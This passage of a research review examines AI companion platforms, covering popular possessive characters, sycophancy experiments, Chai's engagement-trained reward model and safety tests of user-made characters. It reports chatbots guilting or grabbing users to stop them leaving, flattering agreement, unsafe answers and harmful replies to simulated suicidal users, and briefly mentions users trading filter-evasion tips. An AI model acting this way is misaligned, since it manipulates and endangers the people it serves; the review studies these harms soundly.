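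Another problem is that interaction counts never go down, so a character from 2022 has had three more years to accumulate messages than one from 2025. Kieserman and colleagues used a snapshot of these counts and did not compare characters of the same age. If a larger share of early characters were possessive, possessive characters would be overrepresented among those with the most interactions even if users had no preference for them.

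That shift would have to be large to explain the whole difference. Suppose only the oldest quarter of characters had had enough time to reach the top. If 18% of that quarter were possessive but only 6% of the rest, the overall average would be 9%, and age alone would double the share of possessive characters at the top. Creators would therefore have to have become a third as likely to write possessive characters. There is no sign of such a change, but nobody has published the figures by date of creation that could rule it out.

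The sample also leaves out creators who had no character on the curated list. This helps the comparison by making the creators in the two groups more alike, but the random sample may not represent characters from people who make only one or two that the company never listed. If those characters are less often possessive, the true ratio for the whole platform is higher than 2.2, and if they are more often possessive, it is lower.

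A platform can also make one type of character easier to find. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps, three of which let users share characters. One of these, Linky, has a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese fiction for a lover whose devotion becomes obsessive and often violent, so users can find possessive characters without searching for them. All three apps show how much people use each character and reward the creators of popular ones with in-app currency. A creator on Linky can therefore earn currency by adding a character to the Yandere category if it becomes popular.

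Finally, the result depends on who was using Character.AI. About 20% of popular characters and 14% of random ones had school settings, which Kieserman and colleagues take as a sign of a young audience. Stated ages are less clear evidence because most descriptions don't give one. They found that about 5% of popular descriptions and 4% of random ones explicitly include a character aged 13 to 17, but the true shares could be much higher. An older audience might prefer different characters, as might users of a platform that allows explicit sex.

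### Whether conversations match the descriptions

The best evidence about actual conversations on Character.AI comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom donated chat histories containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Language models summarized the sessions and identified their themes, which could overlap. Romantic or intimate role-play occurred in 68.0% of sessions, emotional and social support in 80.3%, and dark or risky role-play, involving illegal or taboo situations, in 30.7%.

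The 68% isn't directly comparable to the 63% of popular characters with intimate descriptions, because a session can become romantic even if the creator wrote nothing romantic, and one person can have dozens of sessions with the same character. The donors chose which chats to share and may have held back the most embarrassing ones, in which case the true shares of romantic and dark role-play would be higher. All the donors were adults who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so they were not newcomers.

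A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) chose a user-made character from a book she had not read. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party because other people would look at her. When she tried to end the relationship, he talked about suicide. The character in the book had a mental illness, so the model may have followed the book more closely than she realized. Either way, the possessiveness was not apparent to her when she chose him.

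One Reddit user said a Character.AI character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others complained that characters started flirting during family role-play. In tests by Kieserman and colleagues, a conversation quickly turned romantic after one of the researchers asked a character its age. However, complaints that the characters were not sexual enough were far more common, because Character.AI's filters often cut scenes short.

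The model can therefore add romance to a character whose description is neutral, and the filters can remove some romance from a character whose description is romantic. If the model adds romance to all characters equally, popular and less popular characters could differ much more in their descriptions than in what users experience. The descriptions are also weak evidence of how much popular characters flatter users or whether they give less safe answers.

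### Romance fiction and the worry about young users

Kieserman and colleagues think that most of these characters have more in common with romance novels and fan fiction than with artificial partners. Julia Kieserman, the study's lead author, makes much the same comparison in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*. Powerful men, jealous lovers and enemies who fall in love are standard in such fiction. The researchers suspect that the kidnapping plots come from romantic fantasy novels such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which retell the old story of a woman who falls in love with her captor. Lee and Joseph also consider most of what they saw fairly harmless fan fiction, of a kind people have long shared on other sites.

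The same character types also appear without a catalog of user-made characters. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) examines an AI boyfriend that the Chinese social app Soul wrote for its users. He is largely modeled on the "bossy CEO", a stock hero of Chinese romance. Soul chose this personality without any competition among creators, so the type can spread without engagement counts. Participants in the study found him dismissive and controlling, which shows that a familiar romantic type does not please everyone.

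Users' accounts of their motives only partly support the view that they come for fiction. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, just 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Many people who come for a story evidently also form some kind of attachment to the character.

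The comparison with fiction explains where possessive and violent characters come from, but not why they are twice as common among the most popular characters. Fan fiction readers may favor them too, so that possessive lovers are also twice as common in the most popular stories as in the average one. If so, the selection on Character.AI would not be new. Neither Kieserman and colleagues nor Lee and Joseph compared popular stories with average ones.

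People who worry about young users object that, even if the plot is the same, a chatbot differs from a novel because it addresses the user by name, responds to what the user does and has no set ending. ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group, stresses that Character.AI was open to children from the age of 13 and full of characters based on celebrities and fictional figures that appeal to them. A 13-year-old with little experience of relationships may be less able than an adult to recognize a controlling boyfriend as a convention of the genre.

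The researchers share some of this concern. Kieserman and colleagues point out that adults can use fiction as cover to write child characters and make them flirt. They also found users who described themselves as addicted, several of whom posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more of use in a day. Some wrote about missing classes and homework, which suggests they were students. Lee and Joseph are concerned about women who spend a lot of time with more powerful male characters, and call for research on the women's mental health.

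Neither study can show whether possessive characters harm the people who talk to them. Lee and Joseph analyzed only what creators wrote. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, but people chose to write about their experiences, so the posts cannot show how common harm is. It should be easier to find out whether teenagers were responsible for these characters' popularity. Kieserman and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors that November. Researchers could record the same characters' public interaction counts on two dates after the closure and calculate the increase. If possessive characters still gained interactions faster than the rest, adults would have to be a large part of the reason.

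## Whether flattery and clinging keep users talking

Three of the ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's sample greet the user with hostility: Alice the Bully bumps into the user on purpose, Scaramouche taunts the user, and Sukuna orders the user to bow down. Their popularity suggests that people don't come to Character.AI for compliments, since greetings like these should drive away anyone who did.

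Flattery combines praise, devotion and agreement, but a character can have any of these without the others. One character may be warm and full of compliments. Another may be fixed on the user, like a jealous husband or a bully who ignores everyone else in the class. Separately, the model that plays the character may go along with whatever the user wants, so that the bully apologizes as soon as the user wants an apology. Alice's manner is not at all flattering, but she pays the user constant attention, and the model may let the user get their way.

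The strongest experimental evidence is for agreeing with users, who tend to prefer chatbots that take their side and say they would use them again. A warm tone seems to add little. Chatbots that cling when users try to leave keep them slightly longer, but openly needy or controlling messages also make users want to quit the app. All of these experiments used chatbots built by researchers, so none compared characters from a public catalog.

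### Agreement matters more than warmth

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. People whose chatbot sided with them rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than the others did, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

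Another of the experiments tested agreement and warmth separately. Each of 804 people imagined being in a dispute and read one reply that either defended or blamed them, in the tone of either a close friend or a machine. The defending replies again raised the intention to return by 13%, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on it.

People may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking agreement. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

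In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots in random order: one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. To produce replies without validation, they had a model write a reply and then removed any leftover validation in a second pass. Asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the agreeing one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so warmth is unlikely to explain the preference.

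People who prefer an agreeing chatbot don't necessarily talk to it for longer. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks and asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal problems. The agreeing chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and the difference grew over time. People who used it also became less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But the researchers paid a bonus for finishing and limited each conversation to 20 turns, so they could not tell who would have kept going unpaid.

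Agreement might even shorten some conversations. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the neutral group to feel that they had discussed their problem enough. The question was about talking further with a friend, partner or relative, but the same feeling could lead users to end a chat with a character. On Character.AI, a shorter chat would add less to the character's public count, which apparently grows with every message.

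Compliments can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 224 people a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either changed its stance to match theirs or kept its own. Adopting the user's stance made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral one. Trust probably matters less in a story than in advice, since users don't need to trust a character who plays a bully. But if authenticity works the same way in fiction, a rude character who gives in may be more convincing than one who adored the user from the start.

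### How a hostile character can still give users what they want

Some creators write this change of heart into the character. Kieserman and colleagues describe hostility in such stories as an obstacle that the user has to overcome. In one description, the character is abusive and hates the user, who has suddenly found a way to make him fall in love. That character had 132,753 interactions, compared with a median of about 800 for the random sample. The Reddit user who complained about a marriage proposal after one compliment also wanted the character to fall in love, but not right away.

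But complete obedience seems to bore people. One Reddit user enjoyed writing stories with Character.AI because the characters' lines surprised them. Another complained that a favorite character, once adventurous, had become passive. Perhaps the most engaging character resists for a while and then gives in, which would fit both the bullies' popularity and the preference for agreement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the same bully, one who softens when the user stands up to him and one who never does.

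A chatbot's tendency to go along with users can come entirely from the model. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), a language model played nine at-risk users, including people with depression and eating disorders, in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. Emotion-labeling software classified 40% of Replika's replies as mainly curious and 21% as mainly caring, and found almost no disapproval. About 15% of the replies were harmful, often because Replika echoed or normalized what the simulated user had said. Replika has no public catalog, so competition among user-made characters can't have produced this behavior. Because a program played the users, the experiment can't show whether real people would have stayed longer.

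### What happens when a user says goodbye

Clinging is easiest to measure at the end of a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". The share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

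The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example through guilt, a teasing hint or a refusal to let go. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the share to 31%.

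The researchers used only popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so they could not tell whether obscure ones cling less. Replika's company-designed companion clung slightly more often than Character.AI's user-made characters, which suggests that clinging can occur without competition among creators.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Five copied tactics from the apps, and the sixth was neutral. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye to a fictional app, followed by one of the same five tactics or a plainer neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

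| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

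All five tactics produced more messages than the neutral farewell. Hinting at something left to say produced the most, nearly 16 times as many. (The paper's figure of 14 times is the increase alone.) The ratio is so large because people rarely replied to the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, this tactic added about three messages and less than a minute and a half.

Begging, the purest expression of devotion in the experiment, had the smallest effect on messages and made people much more inclined to quit. The hint about one more thing did not make them more inclined to quit. Jessie can get a user to ask what the one thing is without being devoted to them or even pleasant.

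The statistical analysis linked participants' extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% contained polite replies. In one conversation, the chatbot described grabbing the person's arm, and the person offered to return after eight in the evening.

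A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five-minute and 15-minute conversations. The hint about one more thing worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. People who received the hint showed the same enjoyment as those who received the neutral farewell, but clearly more curiosity.

Part of the effect may be unrelated to manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation by wishing the user a calm and peaceful day, while each of the others gave the user something to answer. An ordinary question about the user's evening plans might also have brought some extra messages, but the experiment did not include one.

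The setting also differs from that of a character platform. Someone who opens a chat with a possessive mafia boss may treat him grabbing their arm as part of the story, and may have chosen him for that kind of behavior. Participants who met Jessie had no such story in mind. People who seek out possessive characters could therefore have less intention to quit.

A rough calculation suggests that the tactics characters use when a user says goodbye add little to their interaction counts. The most effective reply drew 3.4 more messages from the user, or about seven counting the character's answers. If half of all sessions ended with a goodbye, the average session would gain 3.4 messages. That is around 3% of the average session in the chats that Zhang and colleagues collected from Character.AI users, which ran to about 100 messages. Those users were probably more active than most, and the gain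 would be proportionally larger in shorter sessions. Still, these tactics alone are unlikely to explain why possessive characters are twice as common among the most popular characters as in a random sample. Users may like the drama of a possessive character throughout the story.

### How Chai trained its chatbot to keep people talking

A company can also make its model more engaging without deciding whether characters should be kind, cruel or clingy. Irvine and colleagues described in unusual detail how Chai did this, although the experiments date from 2023 and used models that were tiny by current standards.

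1. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, which they used in a version trained further on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
2. They labeled past replies as engaging or not, according to what users did next.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
4. For every new message from a user, the chat model wrote four possible replies. The system showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest.
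5. They tested the system on live users and compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

In symbols, the reward model estimates

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, earlier conversation),

where r is a possible reply and y is 1 if the reply counts as engaging and 0 if it does not. The system then picks the reply with the largest R(r). The chat model itself never changes, and the gain comes entirely from discarding three of its four replies.

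Everything depends on how the company defines y. Irvine and colleagues tried three signals:

- whether the user went on to send more messages, usually at least two;
- whether the user accepted the reply or pressed a button to get a different one;
- how many stars, from one to four, the user gave the reply when the app asked for a rating.

With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened the average conversation by 51%, while one that predicted whether the user would press retry lengthened it by 21%. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened it by 10% at most. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings brought no clear improvement.

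Under the first signal, a normal goodbye counts as a failure. When a user writes that it is time for bed and the character says good night, the user leaves and the reply gets a 0. If the character instead mentions a secret and the user sends two more messages to find out what it is, the reply gets a 1. The labels therefore reward clinging even if nobody at the company asks for it. It is unclear whether this happened at Chai. Irvine and colleagues reported how long people talked, but not whether the winning replies were more flattering or clingy. Two years later, the audit by De Freitas and colleagues found clinging in five apps, and Chai's chatbots did it least often, though the company may have changed its models and methods by then.

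Chai then compared three reward models over 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users. The table shows the change relative to a group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

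The reward model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly affected conversation length but doubled the gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain these results. A platform that ranked replies or characters by conversation length alone could miss much of what makes people return.

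The paper's summary attributes the 30% gain in retention to conversations up to 70% longer, but the reward model that achieved this gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Parts of the paper are also unfinished, with an "X" where some results should be.

Because these tests changed the model behind all of Chai's characters at once, they can't reveal which characters gained from it.

Chai continued to use these measures. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), its researchers judged chatbots by retention and engagement, and called engagement their main objective. They defined retention on day k as

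R(k) = number of the original users active on day k / number of original users.

If 1,000 people join and 150 of them are active 30 days later, R(30) is 15%. Meta's more recent training follows the same general idea but changes the chat model itself.

### Users who want less of it, and users who want more

Reddit posts help explain why people stay, which message counts cannot do. The collection Kieserman and colleagues gathered includes 830 posts about what users themselves called addiction. The researchers found these partly in a small community devoted to the subject and partly by searching for the word, so the number doesn't measure how common the problem is. The posts do include many accounts from people who kept using Character.AI against their own wishes.

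These users said using the platform interfered with their sleep, hobbies and relationships. One used it during lunch, work breaks and all their free time at home. Another averaged almost seven hours a day, hoping to cure their loneliness, and ended up lonelier. Some posted advice on cutting down, such as finding a new hobby. A few said the intimacy made it hard to stop, and one wrote that the characters behaved just as they did in the user's fantasies, with little prompting.

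Other users defended heavy use. One saw it as an escape for people whose reality was too hard to bear. Another was grateful that it had helped them move away from addictions that did real harm. A user recovering from a mental illness acted out situations that had set off past episodes, where nobody could get hurt. Users who spend the same number of hours chatting may therefore regret the habit or value the relief.

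Users also differed in their complaints about sudden sexual advances. Some were merely annoyed that the advances interrupted the story, while others were upset. One person shared a screenshot of a character describing sexual coercion, with a content warning for sexual assault. The model brought up sex in these conversations without the user asking for it, so going along with the user can't explain the advances.

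Still, users more often complained that the characters were not sexual enough. They said Character.AI's filters blocked even kissing and cuddling. Some found this inconsistent, since characters could still make degrading remarks about gender or disability. Several traded tips for getting around the filters. One user, bored after a few messages, now switched between social media apps.

This imbalance is fairly good evidence that many of those who posted wanted more sexual content, but it doesn't show what most users want. People content with the filters have little reason to write about them, and those who dislike sexual content may have left. Kieserman and colleagues warn that strict limits could push users to less regulated platforms.

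Filters can distort the interaction count too. A user who rewrites a scene five times to get it past the filter may send more messages than one whose scene is never blocked, while a user who gives up sends fewer.

### What engagement can reveal about what users want

A randomized test can show that one reply or model leads to more messages than another, but not that people liked it more. When Jessie said there was one more thing to say, people wrote more than those who got a polite farewell, but reported no more enjoyment. The speed of the service also affects the count. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, although the characters were no less appealing.

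Totals also give heavy users more weight. The person who spent seven hours a day on Character.AI counted for up to seven times as much as the average user, who spent a little over an hour. They had concluded that the platform was making them lonelier, but a ranking based on messages or time would still count those hours in favor of showing more of the same characters.

Engagement is still some evidence that users value a character. Someone who returns to a story every evening for a month probably gets something from it, and the people who chose the agreeing chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had tried the alternatives first. Although people who regret their use also return, return visits are better evidence than conversation length, because a single trick is less likely to bring someone back for weeks than to prolong one chat.

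To tell these users apart, a platform would have to ask them. Chai already asked users to rate 5% of its replies, but it asked during the conversation, when users who will later regret the evening may still be enjoying it. A platform could also ask a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time. This would cost little more, and the company could compare the answers for a bully, a devoted boyfriend and a character who lets users log off.

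## Whether popular characters give less safe answers

On most platforms, including Character.AI, popular characters give unsafe answers more often than other characters, by at most about ten percentage points. The difference between character platforms as a whole and general-purpose chatbots is almost five times as large, so users' choice of characters can explain only a small part of it.

Wei and colleagues got these results by asking characters on 16 platforms the same 5,000 questions. In later tests that used whole conversations instead of single questions, a friendly character could do as much harm as a hostile one.

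### How the researchers scored the characters

Wei and colleagues asked 100 popular characters and 100 default-listing characters on each platform questions from SALAD-Bench, a collection for testing how language models respond to dangerous requests. Its 16 categories include toxic content, fraud, privacy violations and risky financial practices. The researchers used a subset of questions that are especially hard for models to answer safely.

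The researchers split the questions at random into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list. Then they shuffled the questions and did the same with the other 100 characters, so each group got the full set. They asked each question twice in a row in a new chat, because some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user writes and some platforms cut long answers short.

A language model called MD-Judge rated the two replies together on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant unsafe. A character's unsafety score is

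U = number of unsafe answers / number of questions assigned.

A character with 30 unsafe answers to its 50 questions scores 0.6, or 60%. For characters meant to produce adult content, the researchers left out unsafe answers to the adult-content questions. This barely changed the platforms' scores because it affected only one of the 16 categories.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 500 answers themselves, and the judge agreed with their labels 85% of the time. That is accurate enough for averages over thousands of answers, but the judge's errors could still distort comparisons between characters if it tends to mistake villains' empty threats for real danger.

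### How popular characters compared with the rest

The platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time on average, ranging from just under 39% on LoveScape to 80% on Joyland. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. Ten general-purpose models averaged 17.7%, and none reached 25%. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

Characters did worst on questions about security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the median platform gave unsafe answers about 80% of the time. The median platform also failed about 60% of the questions that invite stereotypes or false beliefs, which general-purpose models almost never failed. Even characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of the adult-content questions.

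Popular characters scored worse than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms. If popularity made no difference, they would score worse on 13 or more platforms only about 1% of the time. The difference was statistically significant on eight platforms. On some of those, average scores differed by up to 0.1, which is equivalent to five more unsafe answers per 50 questions.

On Character.AI, one of the eight, popular characters were less safe than the platform's other characters, with a p-value below 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tries. The evidence was equally strong for only four other platforms: Joyland, CraveU, JanitorAI and Botify.

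Scores for individual characters are much less reliable than these averages. With only 50 questions, a character that gives unsafe answers 65% of the time could easily score anywhere from 52% to 78%. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether chance alone could produce the spread of scores on each of the 16 platforms. It could not on any of them, so some characters really are less safe than others on the same platform.

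### Which traits go with unsafe answers

To compare characters from different platforms, the researchers subtracted the platform's overall score from each character's score. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the characters' traits from their public text. The table gives the average difference for each trait in percentage points, and a positive number means that characters with the trait were less safe than their platform's average.

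| Trait | Difference from platform average |
|---|---|
| Sex worker, villain, criminal or adult-content creator | more than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 |
| Enemy of the user | +8.2 |
| Lover or paramour of the user | +7.2 |
| Dislikes the user | +5.0 |
| Overweight | +4.8 |
| Tall | +3.0 |
| Strong | +2.4 |
| Likes the user | −1.9 |
| Friend of the user | −4.2 |
| Physically weak | −8.3 |
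| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 |

A character's race made no significant difference overall to how safe its answers were, and male and female characters scored about the same. School students and business leaders were among the ten occupations with the least safe answers. Both types appear among Character.AI's most-used characters.

Users would expect some unsafe answers, since stories need villains. Wei and colleagues say they do not want to remove every unsafe conversation from fiction. They are more concerned about fictional criminals giving advice that would work in a real fraud. The results for body size are harder to justify. The model may associate size with menace, or creators may give large characters more aggressive personalities.

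### Why popular characters might score higher

The traits that are more common among popular characters seem to explain only part of the gap. Kieserman and colleagues found that violence was ten points more common among popular characters on Character.AI than in a random sample, organized crime five points and intimate relationships twelve. If the extra violent characters were as unsafe as the cruel ones in the table, the extra organized crime characters as unsafe as the criminals, and the extra romantic characters as unsafe as the lovers, they would together raise the popular group's score by about three points. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts characters with more than one of these traits more than once. Wei and colleagues found that popularity was one of the more useful features for a classifier that flags less safe characters, even though the classifier was also given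 the characters' traits.

Popular characters on Character.AI also tend to have fuller descriptions. A detailed role may reduce the model's usual caution more than a name and a short greeting do.

Another possible cause is adult content. On all nine platforms that have both adult and non-adult characters, the adult ones scored worse, even though the researchers had left out their unsafe answers to the adult-content questions. If popular characters on those sites are more often adult ones, that would widen the gap. Adult content can't explain the result on Character.AI, where no character is supposed to produce it.

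The comparison group is also a problem because it came from the default listing, the page that new visitors see. If platforms fill that page with characters that are already popular, the two groups are too similar, and the real gap between popular and ordinary characters is larger than the study found. If platforms keep the riskiest characters off the page, the comparison group is unusually safe, and the real gap is smaller. On Character.AI, the researchers could not sort characters by use, so they took the popular group from the site's own "popular" list. Both groups there therefore reflect the company's choices as well as users'.

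### Whether the model or the character matters more

Suppose a platform's characters give unsafe answers 65% of the time on average, with the popular half at 70% and the other half at 60%. If the popular characters were as safe as the others, the platform's rate would fall to 60%, still more than three times the average for general-purpose models.

The platforms may run less safe models, but part of the gap may also come from role-play itself. In this comparison, the platforms' models were playing characters, while the general-purpose models answered without a persona.

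*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models playing the same companion characters, using 1,300 written combinations of a simulated user, a character and a situation. The simulated user pushed for a particular kind of harmful behavior, which the model playing the companion was not told about. Averaged over conversations of different lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. Because the characters were the same, the choice of model alone changed the rate more than elevenfold.

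Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, and it was among the three safest of their ten general-purpose models. The tests are too different to compare the percentages directly. But a model that is safe when it answers plain questions as itself evidently may not be safe as a companion, so the platforms' high scores for unsafe answers don't prove that they run unusually unsafe models.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) make the opposite comparison, between different characters on the same model. They had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68. Each held 20-turn conversations with three Character.AI characters, all running on PipSqueak 2, and with Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviors such as shaming the user or playing down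 the danger. The table shows how many of the 120 conversations with each chatbot contained at least five harmful behaviors.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI: Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI: Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI: Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
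| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three characters' rates of unsafe answers differ by at most 7.5 points, which could be due to chance with this many conversations. The general-purpose chatbots' rates differ by more than 70 points. Grok was not playing a character and did almost as badly as the Character.AI characters, so a chatbot can have a high rate without role-play. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and its scoring may be biased toward one company's models, but it did not rank its own maker's chatbot first.

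Three characters are too few to represent a catalog of millions, and rates this close to 100% leave little room for characters to differ. Still, both newer studies suggest that a platform would improve safety more by changing its model than by changing which characters become popular.

### Friendly characters in longer conversations

When Wei and colleagues asked characters single questions, those cast as friends scored as safer than average and those cast as enemies as less safe. But few people open a companion app and immediately ask a character how to commit fraud. They talk for a while, and the danger may lie in how the character responds to something they confide.

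In *CompanionSafe*, the average rate of unsafe behavior rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn ones. Only 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations had an unsafe first reply, so a one-turn test would have missed the rest. The study also covered harms that depend on a relationship, such as controlling the user or encouraging infidelity. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, behaved unsafely in 27% of the infidelity conversations.

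Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika gave harmful replies to their simulated at-risk users about 15% of the time, then repeated the test on Character.AI. They chose two neutral, widely used characters, Boyfriend and Arranged Girlfriend, and avoided ones such as Alice the Bully. Over 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% of the replies were harmful. When a character responded with support to a user's plan to do something risky, the reply was harmful 60.3% of the time.

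The researchers steered the conversations toward self-harm, disordered eating and other dangers, so these rates do not describe everyday use. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and it agreed with human readers on about 87% of a sample of Replika conversations. The test included no obscure characters, so it can't show whether popular ones are worse. It does show that a character can cause harm even if nothing in its description is cruel. The characters mostly caused harm by being supportive at the wrong moment.

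The Best Friend and the Bully Cheerleader on Character.AI followed a similar pattern. When the simulated users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, Liao, Lim and colleagues counted an average of 10.6 harmful behaviors per conversation from the friend and 14.8 from the bully. When the users had a plan, the friend averaged 21.2 and the bully 19.7. The bully often shamed users who had no plan, while the friend almost never did. The friend was more likely to agree with harmful beliefs. The text a creator writes for a character therefore seems to affect the kind of harm it does more than the amount.

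Characters may differ more in real use than in these tests. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 98 conversations donated by 47 Character.AI users, excluding role-play unrelated to the user's own life. When users revealed distress or personal beliefs, the characters had no dominant way of responding, whereas GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika to ask questions. The researchers think this variety comes from analyzing many user-made characters together, but they could not check because the transcripts did not include what the creators had written.

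None of these studies compared popular and obscure characters in long conversations on the same platform. A single-question test could rank characters' safety in the wrong order if it penalized a bully character for insults but missed a devoted boyfriend character encouraging a user to stop eating.

### Whether safer characters would lose users

Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, and that platforms may neglect safety for this reason. They also found that characters rarely refuse a question outright, and suspect that platforms accept this to keep users engaged.

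Traffic data offer little support for a general trade-off between popularity and safety. Across the 16 platforms, the rank correlation between monthly visits and unsafety score is about −0.1, or practically none. Character.AI has one of the largest audiences and the third-safest score, while Joyland has a modest audience and the worst score. Platforms differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out a trade-off within any one of them.

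Unsafe answers may also have little to do with why people like a character. Users may choose a mafia boss because he is jealous and dangerous, and the same description may make the model more willing to explain a real fraud. Fraud advice would then be more common among popular characters even though it didn't attract users. Users on Reddit complained about filters that interrupted kissing, which is different from wanting instructions for a crime.

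To test whether safer answers affect engagement, a platform could keep its characters the same and randomly assign users to the current model or a safer one, then compare how many users return over several weeks and how many messages they send. Meta's week-long trials of new models show that companies can run such experiments. The platform would have to test limits on romance, fictional violence and dangerous real-world advice separately, since users may resent one limit and not notice another.

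How a character refuses a request could matter as much as which requests it refuses. A poisoner in a fantasy story can decline to reveal a recipe and stay in character, while a standard safety message ends the scene. If users return just as often when characters refuse in their own voice, platforms could make characters safer with little loss of engagement.

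## Reported cases of harmful user-made characters

Among the harmful characters in lawsuits and news reports, those posing as therapists have by far the largest known audiences. "Psychologist" had 197 million interactions in Lee and Joseph's data, and a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist had 27.4 million. Most of the others had far smaller audiences or audiences of unknown size.

A harmful character with millions of interactions is relevant to selection because users' tastes or promotion by the platform may explain its popularity. A harmful character with a few dozen interactions shows only that anyone could publish it.

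The median character in Lee and Joseph's sample had 373 interactions. A character with 15,000 has about 40 times as many, but still far fewer than the median of 28.8 million in the popular group that Kieserman and colleagues studied.

### The Daenerys Targaryen character and the death of Sewell Setzer

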